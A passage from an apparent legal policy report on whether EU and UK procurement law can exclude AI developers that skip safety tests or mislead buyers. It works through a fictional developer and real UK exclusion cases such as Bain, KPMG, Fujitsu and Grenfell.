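The Dutch ministry can start with the false answer. Alderway gave misleading information that could affect the award, and it was at least negligent because it could have learned the truth by asking the testing team, so the ministry does not have to decide whether the bid team lied. The ministry can add grave professional misconduct as a second ground because a senior manager knowingly broke a specific public promise, and the company left the promise in place and then used it to win marks. The written approval is good evidence of intent, at least for the decision to skip the tests.

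The ministry must let Alderway show that it has reformed. The August results suggest that this model is safe, but they don't show why the company gave a false answer or how it will avoid giving another. As of October, Alderway has promised to take release decisions away from the product team and has hired an auditor, who will report in January 2028. EU law requires concrete measures, and most of Alderway's are still plans. The ministry can find them insufficient, explain why and exclude the company. If national law leaves the choice to the ministry, the ministry should also explain why a milder response, such as removing the marks, would not be enough.

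The English council can reach the same result without deciding whether a safety framework is a professional standard. Alderway gave inaccurate information in the current procurement and gained marks for it. After hearing the company's explanation, the council can find that Alderway acted improperly and so gained an unfair advantage. It must then treat Alderway as an excluded supplier for that contract.

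In March 2028 Alderway bids again, this time to a Spanish agency and an English hospital. The auditor has now reported that no model can be released until the testing team approves it, and that this new rule has delayed one launch. The head of product has left, and somebody outside the sales team checks every safety statement in a bid.

The Spanish agency can still rely on grave professional misconduct, because less than three years have passed. But if it accepts the evidence of reform, it cannot exclude Alderway. The hospital can rely on the false answer to the council, or on dishonesty if it can show that someone who knew the truth approved that answer. It must then decide whether the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur. If it decides they are neither, it cannot exclude the company either.

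If Alderway had answered "no" in June 2027 and explained the delay, it would have lost some marks, but neither buyer would have had much of a case for excluding it. The ministry could have considered exclusion only for the broken promise, and Alderway's candour would have counted in its favour. The council would have had to argue that pre-release testing for cyberattacks was a professional standard, that skipping it was a serious breach, and that a company willing to admit the breach still had questionable integrity.

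## When the AI developer is not the bidder, and other limits on reach

Alderway, the fictional developer that skipped its tests and told buyers it had run them, bid for its contracts itself. Suppose that in November 2027, before Alderway has reformed, a software firm called Brightwell bids to supply a council with an assistant for housing officers. Brightwell wrote the software, but Alderway's model generates the answers, and Brightwell accesses that model through a cloud company.

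The council would pay Brightwell, Brightwell would pay the cloud company, and the cloud company would pay Alderway. Only the council's agreement with Brightwell is a public contract. Brightwell has done nothing wrong, so the council can act on Alderway's misconduct only if the law makes that misconduct count against Brightwell's bid.

### Relying on another company under EU law

Under Article 63 of the directive, a bidder that cannot meet the selection criteria alone may rely on another company's capacities, whatever the legal link between them. The bidder must prove that it will have those resources, for instance with a written commitment from the other company. The buyer also checks that company against the exclusion grounds. If a mandatory ground applies, the buyer must require the bidder to replace the company. If a discretionary ground applies, the buyer may require replacement, and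 national law may make this compulsory.

In June 2021, the Court of Justice explained how this works in *Rad Service* (C-210/20). An Italian health authority excluded a consortium because a company it relied on had not declared its owner's criminal record. According to JD Supra, the offence was negligently causing an injury in breach of workplace safety rules. Italian law required the authority to exclude the consortium without letting it replace that company.

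The court held that EU law does not permit such a rule. According to De Bandt's *The Court of Justice rules on the replacement of undertakings relied on*, the buyer must first let the bidder or the other company present evidence of self-cleaning, and can require a replacement only if that evidence is missing or inadequate. The buyer must also consider whether the bidder could have known about the problem. The consortium said it could not have known, because the conviction did not appear in the public record.

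Brightwell could hardly say the same in November 2027, two months after a newspaper exposed Alderway. Its bigger problem would be the court's last condition, that a replacement must not in effect create a new bid. If the buyer scored the accuracy of the assistant's answers, a different model would give different answers and might deserve a different score. Brightwell would be in a much better position if it had built and tested its software with two models from the start.

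### Subcontractors under EU law

Article 71 allows buyers to check subcontractors against the exclusion grounds, and the same rules on replacement apply. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tim SpA* (2020), in which the Italian purchasing body Consip excluded Tim over a subcontractor's alleged breach of disability employment rules. In the ruling, reproduced in *ECJ 30 January 2020, case C-395/18 (Tim)* (2020), the court held that national law may allow or even require a buyer to exclude a bidder because of a subcontractor named in its bid, but that the exclusion cannot be automatic.

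The buyer has to consider the bidder's own position. According to the law firm Studio Legale VILDE, this includes what means the bidder had of discovering the subcontractor's violation and whether its bid gave any sign that it could do the work without that subcontractor.

*Tim* concerned a breach of labour law, and the same approach may not cover professional misconduct. Article 71(6) introduces the checks on subcontractors as a way of avoiding breaches of environmental, social and labour law, so Alderway could argue that a buyer may not use them to look into its safety tests. But the provision also mentions the grounds for exclusion "pursuant to Article 57" without singling any out, so the buyer has the stronger argument.

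### Whether a model licence counts

In the EU, whether the bidder, Brightwell, relies on the developer, Alderway, depends largely on what the buyer asks for. If the selection criteria require experience of running software for local government, Brightwell can meet them alone and the buyer does not assess Alderway's record. If they require the ability to retrain the model or correct its dangerous behaviour, Brightwell probably needs Alderway's help. Article 63 then applies, even if the only link between the two companies is a licence.

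Subcontracting is harder, because the directive does not define it. It naturally means that another company performs part of the contract. Article 71 also distinguishes subcontractors from mere suppliers. Its basic duty to name subcontractors after the award does not cover suppliers unless the buyer or the member state extends it to them. A firm that sells cement to a builder is a supplier, and a developer that licenses a finished model looks similar.

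The comparison is weaker if Alderway runs the model on its own servers. Each time a housing officer asks a question, Alderway's computers produce the answer, so Alderway does part of the work throughout the contract.

The UK test for reliance is narrower. An "associated person" is someone the bidder relies on to satisfy the conditions of participation. Section 22 of the Act limits this to joint bidders, subcontractors and guarantors, and section 26 leaves guarantors out for exclusion purposes. A licence therefore cannot make Alderway an associated person unless it is also a subcontract.

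The Act has no general definition of a subcontract either. Its prompt payment rules, in section 73, cover a contract "substantially for the purpose of performing (or contributing to the performance of)" a public contract. A standing licence that serves hundreds of customers would not fit. Similarly, the Welsh Government says that, for exclusions, bidders must list all their intended subcontractors but need not list a company with which they merely have an existing supply contract.

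No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI model. The likely answers, which are inferences from the texts, depend on what the developer actually does:

| How Brightwell gets the model | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| It downloads an openly published model | Not subcontracting | Not subcontracting |
| It uses a cloud company's standard service, and the cloud company runs the model | Probably not subcontracting by the developer | Probably not subcontracting by the developer |
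| It sends questions to the developer's servers on standard terms | Arguable | Arguable, but the guidance points against it |
| It hires the developer to adapt the model for this council | Subcontracting | Subcontracting |

In the EU, Article 63 could still apply to any of these if the bidder needed the developer's capacities to qualify.

In the second arrangement, which is common, Alderway's record would probably not count against Brightwell at all, because an ordinary licence is not a subcontract. A British buyer might object that this result is absurd, since the model is the part of the product most likely to cause harm. That objection is a good reason to change the rules.

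### What a British buyer must check

If Alderway is an intended subcontractor, the council must find out whether it is on the debarment list. According to the Welsh guidance, this duty covers subcontractors at every level of the supply chain. The council may also ask for information to decide for itself whether a subcontractor is excluded or excludable, and the guidance suggests doing so for those that provide key services. The council must always make that assessment for an associated person.

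If the council finds that Alderway is excludable, Brightwell becomes excludable too. Before excluding Brightwell, the council must give it a reasonable opportunity to find another developer. Brightwell could also try to defend Alderway, but the evidence of reform would then have to cover Alderway's own conduct as well as any new checks by Brightwell. If Brightwell replaces the model, the council may reassess the bid, but only for changes directly linked to the replacement.

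If the council has asked for this further information about subcontractors and Brightwell hides the developer by withholding it or giving a misleading answer, section 30 requires the council to exclude Brightwell from that competition.

Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025* (2025) advises suppliers to check the debarment list regularly for companies they expect to help deliver a contract. A listed developer could therefore lose business even where the law does not strictly apply to it, because a software firm choosing between two similar models would have a reason to avoid the listed developer's.

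### Writing safety into the tender instead

Section 56 of the UK Act generally prohibits references to a particular producer or supplier, so it would be risky for a buyer to try to close the gap by writing "no Alderway models" into its requirements.

The contracting authority can instead give marks for evidence that the developer tested the version on offer. It could also require bidders to have the technical ability to correct unsafe behaviour in the model, if that is proportionate to the contract. A bidder without that ability would need a binding subcontract with someone who has it, probably the developer, which would then be an associated person.

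The contract can require Brightwell to name the model, report any change of developer and switch to another model if a regulator finds serious misconduct. These terms work whether or not a licence is a subcontract. For most councils, they are probably more useful than a long argument about associated persons.

### Corporate groups and investors

Under the UK rules, a bidder's connected persons include its directors, its parent and subsidiary companies, anyone with significant influence or control over it, and any company over which it has such influence or control. If Alderway's British subsidiary bid for a contract, Alderway's misconduct could therefore count against it. The subsidiary could not solve the problem by offering a replacement, as it could if the misconduct were a subcontractor's.

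Two companies are not connected merely because they share a parent. For example, a ruling against the company that runs X in Ofcom's investigation could count against xAI in a later bid for a British contract if one company owned or controlled the other. If they only shared a parent, the buyer would need another link, such as misconduct by the parent itself or by a person who controlled both.

Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three investors sell cloud services to governments. When one of them bids, the developer is a connected person only if the investor has the right to exercise significant influence or control over it, or actually does so. A shareholding does not establish this by itself, so a buyer would want to know whether the investor can appoint the developer's directors or block its major decisions.

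In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The authority was applying a merger-law test, and OpenAI has since restructured, so a buyer could start from the finding but could not treat it as conclusive.

Even if the connection exists, the authority can decide not to exclude the bidder because the connection is weak. It must also explain why the misconduct brings the *bidder's* integrity into question. A cloud company's integrity would be seriously in question if it knew that safety tests were missing and kept advertising the model as fully tested, but not if it learned of the missing tests from the newspaper.

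The EU directive has no equivalent of a connected person. The criminal grounds cover convictions of people who manage or control the bidder, but the discretionary grounds refer only to the "economic operator" itself. Alderway's Irish subsidiary could say that it had never skipped a test. But it would probably have to rely on its parent to show that it could supply and maintain a model, and the buyer could then check the parent under Article 63.

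### Contracts already signed

Exclusion does not cancel existing contracts, but section 78 of the UK Act adds an implied right of termination to every public contract. An authority can terminate if the supplier has become excluded or excludable since the award, or if the authority discovers that the supplier already was. The parties cannot contract out of this right.

An authority that knew about the misconduct and awarded the contract anyway cannot later end it on the same facts. In other cases, it must give the supplier notice, reasons and a reasonable opportunity to respond. Under the Welsh guidance, authorities should consider how long the contract has left, how relevant the misconduct is, what termination would cost, and how it would affect public services.

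The right to terminate is much weaker when the misconduct is further down the supply chain. An authority can terminate because of an ordinary subcontractor only if it asked about subcontracting before the award, and it must let the supplier drop the subcontractor first. If Alderway is only a licensor, the council cannot terminate under section 78 and would have to rely on whatever terms it wrote into its contract with Brightwell.

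Article 73 of the EU directive gives buyers less power to terminate. Member states must let buyers terminate if the contractor should have been excluded at the time of the award because of a criminal conviction. The article does not cover grave professional misconduct, or anything a contractor does after signing. National law or the contract may go further, but a Dutch ministry that discovered Alderway's false answers after signing could not rely on Article 73 alone.

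### Buying through existing frameworks

Under the UK Act, a framework may not permit an award to an excluded supplier. Before each order, the buyer must consider whether the supplier is excluded and, according to the Welsh guidance, should consider whether it is excludable. Section 48 also gives the buyer an implied right to leave a supplier out of a competition under the framework if the supplier is excluded or has become excludable.

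If an authority began procuring a framework before 24 February 2025, the previous regulations still govern it and the orders placed under it. Those regulations allow authorities to exclude a supplier for grave professional misconduct, but they do not provide for a debarment list.

The directive does not require EU buyers to repeat the exclusion checks before every order under a framework. They may exclude a company "at any time during the procedure", which arguably includes a new competition between the companies on the framework. It is less clear that this covers an order placed without competition, so the authority setting up the framework would benefit from including an express right to suspend a supplier.

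### Purchases outside the rules

Small purchases fall outside both regimes. As passed in 2023, the UK Act set the threshold for most goods and services at £138,760 for central government and £213,477 for other authorities, including VAT, and ministers can revise these figures. A council that pays £40,000 for a year's chatbot subscriptions does not have to run the Act's exclusion checks. It needs no statutory ground to refuse to buy from Alderway, but it must act rationally and follow its own purchasing rules.

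Deliberately undervaluing a contract to avoid the Act is unlawful. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, poor performance on a contract below the threshold can still be a ground for exclusion from later contracts.

Free trials are a larger gap for AI, because developers have commercial reasons to offer them. Both regimes cover contracts "for pecuniary interest", meaning the supplier gets something of value in return. In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020), a company offered the Slovenian interior ministry access to a legal database for €0. The Court of Justice held that a contract under which the buyer owes nothing is not for pecuniary interest, even if the supplier hopes to gain a useful reference.

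A ministry could therefore test Alderway's model for six months without considering exclusion. If the ministry promised Alderway valuable data in return, the trial might no longer legally count as free. The same reasoning applies to memoranda of understanding, such as those the UK government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. A memorandum that commits neither side to a purchase is not a public contract, but any later paid contract has to comply with procurement rules.

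By then, the department's staff may have learned to use the developer's product and built their work around it. A trial that helped shape the later competition could also give the developer an unfair advantage. Under section 16 of the UK Act, if the authority cannot remove an advantage gained through early market engagement, it must exclude the developer from that competition, whatever the developer's safety record.

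Defence purchases are only partly outside the general procurement rules. The UK Act covers many of them, but its 2023 version sets a higher threshold of £426,955 for most military goods and services. It exempts defence contracts with foreign governments, as well as some research and development services. In the EU, a separate 2009 directive covers military and sensitive purchases. It lets buyers exclude a company for grave professional misconduct. Buyers can also exclude a company that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and they can use secret evidence to do so. The EU treaties allow a state to set procurement rules aside where its essential security interests require it.

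### When an authority may buy from an excluded supplier

Suppose a British court convicts a leading developer of fraud. The conviction is a mandatory ground, and the developer has not reformed. An authority can still award it a contract directly under section 41 if there is an overriding public interest. The Act recognises four situations:

- The contract is necessary to build, maintain or operate critical national infrastructure.
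- It is necessary for the proper functioning of a sector on which the UK's defence, security or economic stability relies.
- Refusing it would prejudice military, security or intelligence operations.
- The need is extremely urgent and no other supplier could meet it in time.

The authority also needs one of the Act's ordinary justifications for a direct award, such as the lack of any reasonable alternative for technical reasons. It must publish a notice that identifies the exclusion ground and explains the public interest. The second situation is the broadest, and a department could argue that the energy or banking sector depends on a particular model. But it would have to show that this contract was necessary, and a better benchmark score would not be enough.

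The EU exception, in Article 57(3), lets member states permit an award despite a mandatory exclusion ground for overriding reasons "such as public health or protection of the environment". Van Garsse and de Mars report that scholars disagree about its scope. Some think it applies when no other company can perform the contract, which raises the question of whether a much higher price or a long delay would also be enough. Van Garsse and de Mars think the article's examples point instead to public interests that are not mainly economic. On their reading, a hospital might keep a convicted developer's diagnostic model because patients would otherwise be at risk, but a tax office could not keep one just because replacing it would be expensive.

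Safety failures will seldom require an exception, because they mostly fall under discretionary grounds. A British authority can take a lack of alternatives into account when applying those grounds. An EU buyer can do much the same through proportionality, even in a country that has made grave professional misconduct a mandatory exclusion ground, although the exception in Article 57(3) does not apply to that ground.

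The small number of frontier AI developers matters more for some contracts than for others. Very few companies may be able to supply a model for advanced cyber defence, but many more can supply one that summarises housing letters. For the housing contract, the shortage of frontier developers is a poor reason to keep one that lied about its tests.

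## How the UK has used exclusion against large suppliers

British public bodies could exclude suppliers for serious misconduct long before the Procurement Act, but they have seldom excluded a large one. In the four most prominent recent cases, the government formally excluded only the consultancy Bain, and it ended that exclusion early. The accountancy firm KPMG and the technology company Fujitsu agreed to stop bidding instead. The first investigations under the new Act, into seven companies criticised over the Grenfell Tower fire, have been on hold since July 2025.

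None of these companies was an AI developer, but the cases show how ministers behave when a supplier is large, the evidence against it is damaging and the law lets them choose whether to exclude it.

### Bain: excluded for work in South Africa

From 2015 to 2017 Bain & Company, an American consultancy, advised South Africa's tax authority. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo reported in January 2022 that Bain had colluded with President Jacob Zuma and the tax authority's head in a restructuring that badly weakened the authority. Bain admitted mistakes and repaid its fees, but denied knowingly taking part in corruption.

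In August 2022 the Cabinet Office excluded Bain for three years. The minister responsible, Jacob Rees-Mogg, concluded that Bain was guilty of grave professional misconduct that made its integrity questionable. This was the test in the regulations that then applied the EU directive in the UK. The UK had no debarment list at the time, so the Cabinet Office could decide only for its own procurements and had to rely on other departments to do the same.

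Bain challenged its three-year exclusion in court. The Cabinet Office lifted the exclusion in 2023, well before it was due to end, after reviewing Bain's reforms. The case therefore never settled whether a fixed three-year exclusion was compatible with the right to self-clean. South Africa's treasury barred Bain from public contracts there for ten years over the same conduct.

The Bain case matters to AI developers because the misconduct happened abroad, for a foreign client, and no British court or regulator had ruled on it. A foreign inquiry's findings were enough for a minister to act. Bain's London office had not done the South African work, and the new Act's rules on connected persons would make it easier than under the old regulations to exclude a supplier for a connected company's misconduct.

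The Zondo commission spent more than three years taking evidence and made findings about what Bain's people knew. Nothing comparable exists for any AI developer. The outside investigators who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in did not look into whether managers were at fault.

### KPMG: a pause instead of a decision

KPMG came close to exclusion a few months before Bain. In the summer of 2021 a tribunal fined it £13 million over its advice on the sale of Silentnight, a bed manufacturer. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, was also alleging that KPMG staff had misled its inspectors about several audits, including that of Carillion, a large government contractor that collapsed in 2018.

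That December, KPMG agreed to stop bidding for central government work after the Cabinet Office warned that it could face exclusion for grave professional misconduct. It resumed bidding early in 2022, once the Cabinet Office was satisfied with the firm's account of what it had changed.

In July 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million for misleading the inspectors. Staff had given them false documents, including meeting minutes written after the event. This was the most damaging finding, and it came several months after the pause had ended.

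Giving false records to an inspector is close to what a buyer would fear most from an AI developer. If a developer came under investigation for faking its safety tests, a voluntary pause would let the developer avoid a finding of misconduct and the government avoid a lawsuit. Other buyers would gain very little, because they would have no decision or reasons to rely on, and the developer could return before anyone had established the facts.

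### Fujitsu: a pledge with exceptions

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that victims had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by October 2026. Paul Patterson, a director of Fujitsu's European business, told MPs in January 2024 that the software had "bugs and errors" and that Fujitsu had helped with the prosecutions.

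The government has not used any exclusion power against Fujitsu. In January 2024 the company promised to pause bidding for government contracts until the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal had finished. According to the Good Law Project's *IT firm behind Post Office scandal bags government contracts*, the promise had three exceptions: existing customers, work for which there was "an agreed need" for Fujitsu's skills, and procurements it was already taking part in. The promise also did not cover extensions to existing contracts.

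The pause had some effect. Patterson (2026), in *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating to government contract extensions*, counted 49 government tenders for which Fujitsu had chosen not to bid. Much other work continued, however:

| Work since the pledge | Value | Why the pledge allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Six public contracts from January to September 2024 | About £1.4 million | The pledge left room for existing customers and government requests |
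| Land registration system for Northern Ireland | £125 million | Fujitsu was already the preferred bidder |
| Extensions of government contracts since May 2024 | About £500 million if they run to term | Extensions were outside the pledge |
| Horizon, from April 2026 to March 2027 | £41 million | The Post Office asked for the extension |

The first figure comes from City AM's *Fujitsu won £1.4m in public contracts since pledge to stop bidding*, and the second from The Independent. Patterson gave MPs the third in January 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026). The last is from Sky News' *Post Office agrees fresh extension to scandal-hit Fujitsu Horizon deal*. Some of these amounts may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. Fujitsu has also won a place on Technology Services 4, a large public framework, which it says it will use only for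 "extensions and rebidding" (The Stack's *Horizon supplier Fujitsu makes it into multi-billion-pound public sector framework*).

Leaked documents suggest that Fujitsu's managers did not regard the pause as a ban. Computer Weekly reports that senior staff called it "an extra gateway" and told colleagues they could still bid through willing partners.

Replacing Fujitsu has proved difficult. The official reason for one Horizon extension, given in a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, was that delays to the replacement system made it impossible to switch in time. In June 2026 the Post Office had still not signed part of the replacement contract, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026). Patterson told the committee that Fujitsu did not want to extend the Horizon contract and would walk away from its government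 contracts if asked, though he thought this would harm the country.

In March 2026 the Business and Trade Committee recommended that Fujitsu make an interim payment towards compensation and extend its pause, except where critical public services needed the company. It also asked the government to publish all its contracts with Fujitsu. In July the government said it was seeking a substantial contribution, but that the amount depended on the inquiry's second report (McDougall, 2026, *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*). November headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that Fujitsu's contribution was coming "very soon" and that the company was in line for another £24.8 million of public money.

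The Cabinet Office has said that it will act "where appropriate" on the inquiry's final findings, but by then it may be too late to rely on the original conduct. If the three-year limit for professional misconduct applies as the Act is worded, it began no later than January 2024, when Patterson gave evidence, and arguably as early as 2019, when the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable. Authorities would have until January 2027 at the latest. After that, they would need the final report to identify new misconduct, or would have to argue that the inquiry is an "other authority" whose findings count as a ruling.

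An AI developer could make a similar promise, probably at even less cost. If the pause allowed sales through partners, the developer would keep its business with cloud companies and software firms. To be useful, the promise would have to cover resellers and contract extensions, specify who decides on exceptions, and last until the developer has shown what it has changed.

### Grenfell: manipulated safety tests

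In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, in September 2024, blamed, among others, the companies that made and installed the tower's new cladding.

Two days after the Procurement Act took effect, the government announced that it intended to investigate seven companies for professional misconduct. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) names them. Arconic made the cladding panels. Saint-Gobain was included because it had owned Celotex, which made most of the insulation, and Kingspan had made the rest. Studio E was the architect, Rydon the main contractor, Harley Facades the cladding subcontractor and Exova the fire safety adviser.

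The law firm Taylor Wessing thought the government could probably establish professional misconduct because the inquiry's criticism was so severe. The inquiry had found "systematic dishonesty" and deliberate strategies to manipulate safety tests and mislead the market. Even if the government had established misconduct, each authority would have decided for itself whether to exclude the companies.

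The government paused the investigations after only a few months. Prosecutors and the Metropolitan Police contacted the Cabinet Office shortly after the announcement and wrote formally in May to suggest a pause, according to Rayo's *Grenfell investigation into banning firms, paused*. They feared that the procurement investigations could prejudice the criminal investigation and any trials. On 10 July 2025 the minister in charge agreed to wait until these were over. McFadden (2025), in *Procurement Act 2023 investigations*, said that the government had reached no conclusion about the companies and that authorities could still make their own decisions about them. Grenfell United, which represents some survivors and bereaved families, called the pause "a disgrace and an insult".

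In autumn 2026 the police gave prosecutors evidence on 20 companies and 54 people over the Grenfell fire. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that the potential offences include corporate manslaughter and fraud, and that prosecutors will decide on charges before 14 June 2027. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers expect the cases to be hard to build because there are many potential defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex.

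Corporate manslaughter and fraud are mandatory grounds, so waiting for a conviction for either could lead to a much stronger listing than the government could have made in 2025. McFadden gave this as a reason to restart the investigations after any convictions. But if the pause ends without convictions, the original ground may have expired. Taylor Wessing expects the government to count time from the inquiry's report of 4 September 2024, because that was when the misconduct became evident. A three-year limit would then end in September 2027, less than three months after the deadline for charging decisions and almost certainly before any trial could finish. A supplier could argue for an earlier start date, since the inquiry heard much of the evidence in public years before it reported. The government reads the time limits as allowing five years, which would give the minister until September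 2029.

This case is the closest of the four to an AI safety failure. A manufacturer that manipulates a fire test and then advertises the result is acting much like a developer that rigs a test for dangerous capabilities. Some of the seven companies only made materials, which contractors fitted to the tower, much as a software firm builds a developer's model into a product for a council. In early 2025, at least, ministers were willing to investigate companies that far up the supply chain.

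More than seven years passed between the fire and the first investigation notices, and the pause could add several more. A developer may release many generations of models in that time. If prosecutors became involved in an AI incident, a debarment investigation would probably have to wait for them too.

### What is on the debarment list

In the latest official confirmation, on 3 August 2026, more than 17 months after the regime began, the Ministry of Defence (2026) replied to a freedom of information request that "no suppliers have been added to the debarment list". The published *Debarment List* was a blank table with a note that it would stay blank until a minister decided to add a supplier.

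There appears to be no official total of how many suppliers the Debarment Review Service has considered. The seven Grenfell investigations are public because ministers announced them, but the Act does not require the service to publish how many referrals it receives or turns down. An empty debarment list could therefore mean that few people have referred suppliers, that the service has rejected most referrals, or that its investigations are still under way.

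### Why the government so rarely excludes

Criminal proceedings are the best-documented reason for delay, but they explain only some cases. The Grenfell investigations stopped at prosecutors' request. The police are investigating the Horizon scandal and were focusing on 15 suspects by the end of November 2026, but the government has cited the public inquiry as its reason for waiting in Fujitsu's case. No criminal case held up a decision on KPMG.

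Dependence on the supplier clearly matters in Fujitsu's case. The Independent reports that James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the victims, asked in the House of Lords whether the country was "over a barrel" to the company. The Post Office could not simply switch Horizon off, and other departments chose to extend their contracts. Dependence is a good explanation for the extensions but a poor one for the lack of any formal decision, because even after a listing for professional misconduct, departments could have kept Fujitsu where they needed it and refused it new work elsewhere. Taylor Wessing similarly says that debarring a major construction contractor could disrupt existing supply chains and might make authorities reluctant to enforce a discretionary ground.

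An AI developer could reach the same position quickly. If a department builds its casework system around one model and never tests another, it will find reasons to extend the contract whatever the developer has done.

Fear of litigation may deter officials from excluding suppliers, but there is less evidence for this. Bain sued and the government ended its exclusion early, which would make officials cautious. But Bain had also offered evidence of reform, which the law required the government to consider. The new Act's narrow right of appeal should reduce the risk to ministers, but it is untested because no supplier has yet been listed.

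Finally, the threat of exclusion might deter misconduct even if the government never carries it out. Fujitsu's British business has suffered. DIGIT reports that it has announced redundancies affecting 10% of its UK workforce and received £360 million from its parent company since 2024, while insiders describe lost contracts and damage to its reputation. Fujitsu says the latest payment is unrelated to its talks about compensation. Patterson told MPs that the company had replaced its UK management and hired outside advisers on ethics.

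Still, the scandal itself may have caused most of this. The committee found that Fujitsu's public sector revenue was still growing, and in January 2026 the company had set aside nothing in its accounts for compensation. It had agreed to contribute but had paid nothing after two years of limited bidding. If the threat of exclusion were a strong deterrent, Fujitsu should have paid something by then.

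The list may be empty largely for a simpler reason. Contracting authorities exclude few suppliers themselves, as Foster and colleagues found, so they send the service few cases to investigate. Bain, Fujitsu and the Grenfell companies each came to ministers' attention through a public inquiry and years of campaigning. If an AI developer's failure attracted less publicity, an investigation would depend on a procurement officer noticing the failure, deciding to exclude the company and reporting the decision.

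## Proposals to change the grounds, and whether AI safety should be named

On 9 September, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (2026), which EU institutions also call the Public Procurement Act. It would replace the 2014 directive and collect the EU's exclusion grounds in one law. Spain and Germany would no longer have their own versions of the rules.

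The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the text. Ministers debated it on 3 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). The regulation would not apply until two years after it enters into force, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed on it in 2027, authorities would use the 2014 rules until at least 2029.

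Most of what is known about the individual grounds comes from a draft that leaked in July. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) warned that the draft was an internal working document and could change significantly. The Commission's September press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), confirms the single regulation, the automatic checks and the new attention to security, but does not describe the individual grounds. The July clauses show what the Commission was planning at the time, and the September proposal may differ on any of them.

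### One catalogue of grounds

In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its July draft, the European Commission complains that exclusion grounds are scattered across 11 sector-specific laws. It planned to move the serious crimes into a single list of mandatory grounds. Breaches of EU rules on waste shipments, ecodesign and pay transparency would lose their separate grounds and fall under a general discretionary ground.

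The title of the September proposal lists the waste shipment and ecodesign regulations among the laws to be amended, which fits the July draft. It does not list the pay transparency directive, so that part of the plan may have changed.

| Matter | 2014 directive | July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes leading to mandatory exclusion | Six types | Twelve types |
| Length of exclusion after a conviction | Up to five years | Five years, unless the judgment sets another period |
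| Self-cleaning after a conviction | Normally available | Not provided for |
| Discretionary grounds | Nine, which a member state may make mandatory | Seven, with the choice left to each authority |
| Maximum period for discretionary grounds | Three years | Five years |

The six new types of crime include environmental offences, breaches of EU sanctions, some offences linked to deforestation, and child sexual abuse, including offences involving abuse images. The child sexual abuse offences are the closest to an AI safety failure. If a court convicted a developer's chief executive of deliberately distributing abuse images through its model, every authority would have to exclude the company. A developer that had been careless about what its model could produce would be unlikely to face such a conviction.

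Grave professional misconduct would remain a discretionary ground with its current wording. A developer excluded for it could still present evidence of self-cleaning, and authorities would have to consider how early and how fully it had cooperated with investigators. But the longer time limit would hurt the developer. If the new rule applied to the false answer that the fictional Alderway gave in June 2027, buyers could hold it against the company until June 2032 instead of June 2030.

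Convicted companies would be worse off under the July draft, which offers self-cleaning only for the discretionary grounds. A developer convicted of defrauding an EU research fund could replace its whole management and still be excluded for five years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusion is meant to protect the buyer, not punish the supplier. Neither the Commission's press release nor Loyens & Loeff's summary of the published proposal mentions self-cleaning, so the restriction may not have survived.

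A smaller change could make it harder to exclude AI suppliers. The 2014 directive lets authorities exclude a supplier for negligently giving them misleading information that could affect the award. In the July draft, the nearest ground covers serious misrepresentation about exclusion or selection, and suppliers that have "otherwise undertaken to unduly obtain advantages". That phrase suggests a deliberate attempt. Alderway's bid team claimed not to know about the missing tests, so under the draft the Dutch ministry might not be able to rely on the team's carelessness. It would have to show that someone meant to gain an advantage, or rely on grave professional misconduct instead.

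### What the automatic checks would find

Under the July draft, companies would use an electronic eligibility service connected to national databases. If the service could assess a ground automatically, the authority would have to accept the result. Member states would have until 15 December 2030 to connect their databases, starting with criminal records, unpaid taxes, social security debts and insolvency.

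This works well for facts that officials can check in a database. A council in Denmark could learn that a bidder had a fraud conviction in Portugal without asking for a certificate or trusting the bidder's declaration.

It would do much less for AI safety, because a computer can find a conviction but cannot decide whether releasing an untested model was grave misconduct. The draft does not require anyone to connect a database of AI Act decisions, although it allows for "any other structured evidence". The AI Office could usefully supply such decisions to the service, so that authorities would see them without having to accept an automatic verdict on the developer.

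### Whether a breach of the AI Act would fit

The AI Act does not appear in the July draft's list of exclusion grounds, nor is it among the many laws that the September proposal would amend. A fine under the Act would not trigger mandatory exclusion, because it is not a criminal conviction for one of the listed offences.

The most promising route is the discretionary ground for breaching "relevant Union legislation". An authority using it would have to prove a breach, but not that the breach was grave or cast doubt on the supplier's integrity. If the AI Act counted as relevant legislation, an authority could rely on a Commission decision against a developer to exclude it, with far less argument than it needs today.

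Whether a law on AI models counts depends on Article 2(4) of the draft, which identifies the relevant obligations. The article looks like the successor to the present ground on environmental, social and labour law. The three sector laws that the Commission planned to absorb into it fit those categories, since they concern waste, the environmental design of products and equal pay. A developer would argue that a law on AI models fits none of them.

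An authority could reply that the ecodesign regulation is a product law too, and that some of the AI Act's high-risk rules protect workers. That argument is somewhat persuasive for recruitment software, but barely so for a developer that failed to test whether its model could help build a biological weapon. Unless Parliament or the Council adds the AI Act to the relevant legislation, an authority would be safer relying on grave professional misconduct.

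### Security grounds and unsafe AI

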